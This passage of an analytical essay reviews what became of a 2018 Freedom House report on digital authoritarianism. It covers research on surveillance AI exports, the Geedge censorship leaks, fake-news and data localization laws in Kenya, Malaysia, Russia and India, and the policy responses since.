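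In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues started from Feldstein's sources and built a much larger dataset of 1,636 deals made between 2008 and 2021. China had the most, with 250, but the United States was close behind with 215.

Rich countries buy more of everything, and most mature democracies are rich, so a simple count of surveillance AI sales can mislead. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared those sales with sales of other advanced technologies, such as robotics. On this measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, though the margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 42 points. For the United States, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

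They also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. They saw no such pattern in mature democracies or in China's other technology exports, and imports had not been rising before the unrest. This is some of the best evidence for the demand-side explanation, because it suggests that governments buy the technology when they feel threatened. However, the measure of unrest is broad, since it is based on news reports and counts events such as "demands" and "disapproval" along with protests and violence.

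The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of elections, but that doesn't show the cameras caused it. A frightened government might buy cameras and rig the next election out of the same fear.

*Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary from Stanford University's CDDRL, describes an attempt by Erin Carter and Brett Carter to measure the effect of Huawei projects on the countries that received them. They studied 153 projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth more than $1.5 billion. They compared each recipient with a "synthetic control", a combination of countries that had not received a project, weighted so that its record before the project resembled the recipient's. Any gap that opened between the two afterwards is the project's estimated effect.

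Digital repression rose in autocracies that received Huawei technology, but there was no systematic rise in democracies. The Carters attribute this difference to courts, legislatures, the press and civil society, which usually restrain elected governments. The summary does not give the size of the effect. The method also can't fully separate the effect of the equipment from the intentions of governments that ordered it because they already planned to crack down.

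The Carters also found that autocracies were no more likely than other countries to get Huawei projects, which matches the even spread of telecom equipment in Shahbaz's table. This is compatible with the findings of Beraja and colleagues, who counted surveillance products, whereas most of Huawei's projects were ordinary communications networks. Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than Shahbaz's. China sells networks to almost anyone, its surveillance exports go disproportionately to autocracies, and the equipment probably makes repression worse where nothing restrains the government.

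Leaked files have since provided much more direct evidence that China exports censorship than the press releases about seminars that Freedom House had in 2018. In September 2025 researchers and journalists published findings from more than 100,000 of the company's own documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese supplier with ties to Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall. The documents describe a working system that sits inside internet providers' networks, where it can inspect traffic, block sites and tools for evading censorship, and link activity to individual users. InterSecLab's *The Internet Coup* (2025) identified Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as customers. But Pakistan wanted a national firewall before Geedge sold it one. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) found that it had previously used equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company.

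### Four recommendations and what became of them

Shahbaz recommended that governments impose sanctions, such as asset freezes, on foreign technology companies that knowingly supply surveillance systems for repression in places like Xinjiang. He suggested using the Global Magnitsky Act, a US law that allows sanctions on foreigners for human rights abuses.

The United States acted against the companies he named, but mostly through export restrictions rather than the proposed sanctions. In October 2019, the Commerce Department put Hikvision and Yitu on its Entity List because of their role in Xinjiang. It added CloudWalk in 2020 and two non-Chinese spyware firms, Intellexa and Cytrox, in 2023. A listing restricts a company's access to American technology and components, but it doesn't freeze the company's assets or forbid it to sell cameras to Zimbabwe.

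Feldstein objected that measures aimed at China leave other suppliers alone. The trade data support this. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the study had 8.5 surveillance AI deals, only 2.2 of them with China. Even a complete halt to Chinese exports would have left about three-quarters of the deals in place, though deals vary in size and some buyers were private companies. Feldstein proposed restrictions on democratic and autocratic suppliers alike, with penalties for companies that knowingly sell harmful products to repressive governments. He conceded that many of the 24 countries that rely mainly on China could not get advanced surveillance technology without China. Cutting off Chinese supply would matter most in those countries, but US sanctions have little power to do that when Chinese state banks lend the money for the purchases.

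The Global Online Freedom Act would have filled part of the gap by covering American exporters, whom the Magnitsky sanctions Shahbaz proposed do not reach. It would have required the US secretary of state to designate countries that restrict the internet, banned exports to them of any items that "could be used" for censorship or surveillance, and made internet companies operating there disclose how they protect human rights. Members of Congress introduced it in every Congress from 2006 to 2014, but it did not pass. Shahbaz urged them to try again, but it does not appear to have become law since. The export ban was too broad, since almost any router or camera could be used for these purposes, and the bill would not have applied to sellers in Israel, Europe or China.

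The proposal to build human rights assessments into national AI strategies has had more success, at least on paper. Funk and colleagues noted in 2023 that many governments had published AI strategies without turning them into law. The US government's 2022 blueprint for an AI "bill of rights" was only a set of principles. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use many high-risk systems. It entered into force in August 2024, with duties phased in over several years, but it doesn't stop European companies from exporting systems that it bans within the EU.

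In testimony to a US government commission, which appears in CNAS's *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China’s Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), Paul Scharre argued for working on technical standards as well. He gave the example of draft facial recognition rules at a United Nations agency that would have required databases to store a person's race. Sanctions on individual companies would not address such a rule.

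Some civil society groups were monitoring Chinese deals before Shahbaz recommended it. MISA Zimbabwe was publicising the CloudWalk agreement five months before his report came out. Later work includes an Inside Climate News investigation, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Huawei and Cloudwalk accused of selling technology used to surveil journalists*, and the analysis of the Geedge files.

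Most of what outsiders know about these deals comes from monitoring, which usually happens too late to stop them. Many Huawei contracts contain confidentiality clauses, according to CDDRL. One expert in Zimbabwe told Travers that information comes only from investigative journalists, who "sometimes leak" it. The state controls about 60 percent of the country's media.

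## "Fake news" and data localization laws, and the proposed alternatives

Shahbaz argued that many governments used domestic problems, such as false rumours and stolen personal data, as pretexts for new controls, though he accepted that the problems were real. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, for example, people shared a WhatsApp video that seemed to show a masked motorcyclist snatching a child. The clip came from a Pakistani public-service film against kidnapping, but mobs killed at least two people whom they mistook for kidnappers.

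Calling a law a pretext is a claim about motives, which are hard to prove. The best available evidence is whom the authorities prosecute under it and whether it could plausibly reduce the harm its supporters cite.

### Four ways to police false news

Freedom House counted 17 countries that had passed or proposed laws over the previous year to restrict online media, citing "fake news" and manipulation. It also counted 13 that prosecuted people in 2018 for spreading false information. The first figure is less reliable than the second because it gives a bill that may never pass the same weight as a law in force. The second still counts a country with one prosecution the same as a country with dozens.

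One method was to treat popular social media users as media outlets. Shahbaz wrote that a 2018 Egyptian law required everyone with more than 5,000 social media followers to get a licence from the media regulator. This seems to overstate the law, whose licensing rule covers websites. Personal accounts with at least 5,000 followers come under its ban on false news, and the regulator can suspend or block them. This is still severe, because popular users take on the legal risks of a newspaper without having its lawyers. Russia passed the first law of this kind in Shahbaz's account, on blogs, in 2014 and repealed it in 2017. It revived the idea in November 2024 by requiring owners of pages with more than 10,000 followers to register with the country's regulator.

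Criminal prosecutions are the clearest evidence that governments use "fake news" as a pretext. Egyptian authorities accused two women of spreading false information after they posted Facebook videos condemning sexual harassment. A court sentenced one of them, a Lebanese tourist, to eight years in prison. In September 2018, an appeals court reduced this to a suspended one-year sentence, a change Freedom House did not mention. Neither case appears to have protected anyone from disinformation. The Philippine example is weaker because, although President Duterte called the news site Rappler a "fake news outlet", the attempt to close it in January 2018 was based on alleged violations of foreign funding rules.

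Shutdowns fit the pretext argument less well, because some followed real violence. Sri Lanka blocked four social media platforms in March 2018 while extremists were using Facebook to call for the killing of Muslims. India had more than 100 reported shutdowns that year. Shahbaz objected on practical grounds that shutdowns also stop people from correcting rumours, checking on relatives or finding out which streets to avoid. In support of this, Jan Rydzak's 2019 study of protests in India, *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, found that violent protest tended to increase under shutdowns, though officials may also impose them where they expect trouble.

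Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required platforms with more than two million German users to remove "obviously illegal content" or risk fines of up to €50 million. Shahbaz wrote that platforms had to monitor for such content, but the law only required them to act on complaints. It also relied on existing crimes, such as incitement and defamation, rather than creating an offence of false news.

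Shahbaz worried that companies would interpret these laws without a court and delete lawful posts. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27 percent of the items that people reported under the law, and Twitter removed about 11 percent. The companies were therefore not deleting everything reported, but outsiders could not check whether they had deleted the right items.

A better objection is that the law influenced other countries. In *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019), Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss found that at least 13 countries had adopted or proposed similar rules, including Russia, Venezuela and Vietnam. Governments with much weaker courts were borrowing from a democracy, just as Shahbaz had accused them of borrowing from China.

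### Kenya and Malaysia since 2018

Shahbaz cited Kenya and Malaysia as evidence that semidemocratic countries could resist such laws. Kenyan bloggers had won a suspension of new false-news offences, and Malaysians had elected a prime minister who promised to repeal a law against fake news.

The Kenyan bloggers won their case after almost eight years. The High Court upheld the entire cybercrime act in 2020, according to ITWeb Africa's *Celebrations as parts of Kenya cybercrime law are overturned*. On 6 March 2026 the Court of Appeal struck down the two false-news offences, which it called "akin to unguided missiles". The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kenya court strikes down 'fake news' sections of cyber law* (2026) reported that the judges kept a separate offence of cyber harassment. It carries up to ten years in prison for a message that "detrimentally affects" the recipient, and the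 authorities have repeatedly used it to arrest journalists.

In a second ruling in July, the High Court rejected a 2025 amendment to the Cybercrimes Act that allowed a state committee to order websites blocked without a judge's approval (Gichigi, 2026, *High Court strikes down State website-blocking powers in Cybercrimes Act*). Journalists can still face charges under other parts of the act (Ngugi, 2026, *How Courts Are Narrowing the CMCA's Reach Against Journalists*).

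The false-news offences could also return. Prosecutors have appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that the March judgment leaves a legal vacuum. On 17 July, the court gave the speaker of parliament seven days to file notice of an appeal too (Supreme Court of Kenya, *The Speaker, National Assembly v The Bloggers Association of Kenya*, 2026).

Malaysia got rid of its law much faster. The Anti-Fake News Act lasted from April 2018 to December 2019, but the authorities went on pursuing false news under older laws, according to Kok in *Suppressing Fake News or Chilling Free Speech*. In 2021, during a state of emergency, a different government issued a similar ordinance that lasted less than a year. ARTICLE 19 (2021) called Covid-19 a pretext for the ordinance and noted that the government had bypassed parliament, which was suspended at the time. Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that the ordinance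 did not clearly define the banned content, did not require that it cause real harm, and relaxed the rules of evidence at trials.

The main tool now is Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers "false" content along with indecent, menacing and offensive content. Nazrin, Naidu and Silva (2025), of Malaysia's Centre for Independent Journalism, counted 123 uses of it in investigations and arrests in the first eleven months of 2025. Their count for all of 2024 was 99, which also included charges, so the true increase was probably larger. But the total includes insults to royalty and other speech unrelated to falsehood. An amendment raised the maximum fine to 500,000 ringgit (roughly $120,000), the same as under the repealed act.

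Malaysia's courts have been less help than Kenya's. In 2025 the Court of Appeal declared the words "offensive" and "annoy" in the older version of Section 233 unconstitutional. The Federal Court reversed that ruling in February 2026, though it required prosecutors to show an express intent to annoy. ARTICLE 19's *Freedom of expression implications of the Federal Court decision in Heidy Quah* (2026) argues that people still cannot tell what is illegal.

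Enforcement against false posts continues, often through payments that settle cases without trial. The Star's *Eight cases of fake posts on global supply crisis compounded RM200,000* (2026) reported eight such cases, including claims about fuel prices and the Strait of Hormuz. Ghazali's *After MCMC's RM25k fine over 'fake news', Amanah Youth leader discharged* (2026) reported that the regulator dropped its charge against a party youth leader in October after a 25,000-ringgit fine over alleged fake news.

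Malaysia's internet has still become somewhat freer, according to Freedom House, whose 2025 *Malaysia* report gives it 60 points, up from the equivalent of 55 in 2018. Shahbaz was right that elections and courts can push back, but he wrote when both cases were only beginning.

### More laws, and the first AI cases

Laws against false content spread widely after 2018. In *Chilling Legislation* (2023), Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw counted 78 countries that had passed or amended laws against false or misleading information between 2011 and 2022. That figure is not directly comparable with Freedom House's 17, which covers about a year, includes proposals and draws on only 65 countries. A count of laws also groups together very different rules. Singapore's 2019 act, for instance, lets officials order a correction beside a post or order the post's removal.

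Prosecutions also increased, at least of journalists. The Committee to Protect Journalists' yearly census found 9 journalists in prison on false-news charges in 2016, 28 in 2018 and 34 in 2020. Egypt held 19 of the 28 in 2018. The census counts only journalists who are in jail on 1 December, so it misses ordinary users and anyone arrested and released earlier in the year.

Some governments now apply the same reasoning to AI-generated content. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí banned the unauthorised use of AI to imitate a person's face or voice and the intentional spread of AI-generated disinformation. The law has an exception for journalism, but according to Vesteinsson, the authorities used the law in May 2026 to detain two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. Even if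 he was right, the video's circulation was newsworthy, and the exception should have covered reports about it.

India introduced a broader rule in February 2026. Platforms must label AI-generated content prominently, which Vesteinsson welcomed, but they must also remove any content the authorities flag within three hours of being notified, down from 36. A company can rarely get legal advice on whether a post is satire in that time, so a careful one will usually delete it. Shahbaz saw the same problem in NetzDG, but India's rule makes it worse because the complaint comes from the state.

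### How local storage helps security agencies

The other supposed pretext was the protection of personal data. Freedom House counted 18 countries that had increased state surveillance through new laws or directives since June 2017 (a separate count from the 18 that used Chinese AI surveillance). Democracies were also expanding surveillance. Italy, for example, began requiring telecom companies to keep phone and internet records for up to six years, although the EU's highest court had ruled in 2014 that such rules were a disproportionate intrusion on privacy.

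China, Russia, Nigeria and Pakistan already had data localization laws, which require companies to store data inside the country, and Vietnam's new cybersecurity law included the same requirement. Security agencies can get data more easily when it is stored locally. If Russian police want messages on a server in Ireland, they can send a formal request to the Irish authorities, who may take months and may refuse, or ask the company, which may also refuse. If the server is in Moscow, they can order the company's local staff to hand over the data, threaten to prosecute them, or seize the machine.

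Russia has required companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country since 2015. Rules that took effect in July 2018 also required telecom and other companies to keep the content of users' communications for up to six months and give the Federal Security Service (FSB) unrestricted access to it.

Russia also demanded the means to decode encrypted messages, so that the FSB could read the messages it obtained. The messaging app Telegram refused, and the authorities blocked it in April 2018. Telegram kept finding ways around the block, and the regulator responded by blocking at least 18 million internet addresses, which knocked out news sites, smart televisions and airline ticketing systems. Russia lifted the ban in 2020. Shahbaz called this the most prominent case of Russia enforcing its "data sovereignty", but the dispute was about encryption. The case suggests that local storage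 gives the state much less when a service encrypts its messages well and keeps its staff and keys abroad.

Russia has since moved from demanding access to foreign services toward isolating its own network. In September 2025 it created a register of approved services that internet providers should keep running during shutdowns, including state media and the state-owned messenger Max. In February 2026 it passed a law that lets the FSB shut down the internet once the president issues a decree. Moscow lost mobile internet for 19 days that March. The system does not yet work as planned. Vesteinsson reports that people could not reach even the approved sites during shutdowns around a public holiday in May.

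### The case for keeping data at home

India proposed data localization on privacy grounds, but Shahbaz was sceptical. He wrote that hackers hardly care whether Indians' data are stored in Bangalore or Boston, and that India's own government protected data poorly. Researchers had found breaches that left the data of 1.1 billion people in the national biometric database vulnerable.

This is a good answer to the fear of hackers but not to the fear of foreign governments. Shahbaz criticised Section 702, a US law that allows broad surveillance of foreigners abroad through American companies. An Indian reading that criticism might reasonably want her data kept out of the United States. Localization would only partly help her, because US law can also compel an American company to hand over data it holds in other countries. She would need an Indian provider as well as an Indian server.

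The law enforcement argument for data localization is stronger than Shahbaz allowed. Police investigating a murder may need messages stored on a foreign server, and the formal process for requesting them can be too slow to be useful. But treaties that allowed faster requests, with judicial checks, would solve that problem without giving police easier access to everyone else's data. Localization is also dangerous because the access that helps police investigate a murder also helps them hunt for a dissident.

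Shahbaz returned to the subject with Allie Funk and Andrea Hackl in *User Privacy or Cyber Sovereignty?* (2020), a Freedom House report. They argued that data localization exposes people to more surveillance, especially where courts are weak, and they preferred strong data protection laws and encryption.

India's 2023 data protection act was looser, allowing data transfers abroad unless the government restricts them, though rules issued in 2025 let the government require large companies to keep specified data in India. The act also lets the government exempt its own agencies, which supports Shahbaz's suspicion that privacy was not the only aim.

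Democracies have become less committed to the free movement of data. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, the agreement that had eased transfers to the United States, because of American surveillance. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025 over transfers of Europeans' data to China. Since April 2025, the United States has banned or restricted bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China, Russia and four other countries. These measures are narrower than a requirement to store all data domestically, and they don't make the data easier for local police to reach. But they undercut Shahbaz's ideal of a "borderless" internet and make it harder for Western governments to object when other governments cite national security.

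Researchers agree that data localization has grown but disagree about how much. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes localization and takes money from technology companies, counted 35 countries with such rules in 2017 and 62 in 2021, including indirect restrictions that make transferring data abroad impractical. The OECD counted only explicit requirements and found 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023. More than half of those measures were less than a decade old.

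### What Shahbaz proposed instead

Besides sanctions and AI safeguards, Shahbaz recommended protecting data by law wherever it is stored. His model was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights to see, move and delete their data and applies to companies worldwide that handle Europeans' data. Many more countries have since passed data privacy laws. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 132 countries with such laws at the end of 2018 and 172 in early 2025, and the Gambia passed one that December.

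A data protection law may do little if it isn't applied, and Vesteinsson says Indonesia has lagged badly in applying its own. GDPR-style laws can also be used against journalists. Days after Shahbaz's report came out, Romania's data protection authority cited the GDPR in demanding that RISE Project, an investigative news site, reveal how it had obtained information about a powerful politician. The larger problem, which Shahbaz acknowledged, is that the GDPR does not cover national security, so his model law leaves out the surveillance that most concerned him.

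Shahbaz separately recommended that governments be allowed to access personal data only in limited circumstances and with a judge's approval. The United States has not followed this recommendation. Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, and a proposal to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 vote.

Shahbaz wanted platforms to combat disinformation by labeling bots, working with fact-checkers and adjusting algorithms that promote falsehoods. But he also warned governments against leaving censorship to companies that lack transparency and accountability. To reconcile these positions, he recommended that platforms publish clear rules, try milder measures before deleting content, report on what they remove and let users appeal.

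The EU's Digital Services Act, which replaced most of NetzDG in 2024, turned much of this into law. Platforms must give reasons when they remove a post and offer an appeal. They must also give reasons when they show a post to fewer people, which the author might otherwise never discover. Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2025) would also reserve final decisions on legality and removal for courts. Courts could do this only as a last resort in a small number of disputes, since YouTube alone received over 200,000 complaints under NetzDG in six months.

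The evidence for fact-checking and media literacy lessons as alternatives to these laws is mixed. In experiments in four countries, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) found that fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, with some effects lasting more than two weeks. But fact-checking projects depend on companies that can withdraw, as Meta did when it ended its partnerships in the United States in 2025. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) found that short media literacy lessons helped Americans and educated Indians tell real news from false, but had no effect in a mostly rural sample in northern India, which is discouraging for places like the villages where WhatsApp rumours led to killings.

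Bot labels were probably the weakest idea. A large study of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues had already found in March 2018 that false news spread faster than true news mainly because of people, not bots. Shahbaz was also optimistic about how accurately companies could identify bots, though he recommended a way for wrongly labelled users to contest the label.

Freedom House conceded in 2025 that "implementation has lagged behind rhetoric". Even modest progress can be fragile. Shahbaz wanted a rapid-response fund for emergencies such as shutdowns, when demand for tools to evade censorship suddenly jumps. The Open Technology Fund, which the US government finances, already made emergency grants of this kind, so he was mostly asking for more capacity. In March 2025 the government cut off the organisation's funding, and restored it only after it sued. Less than a year later, Iran began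 a shutdown that kept most of its population offline for about 88 days.
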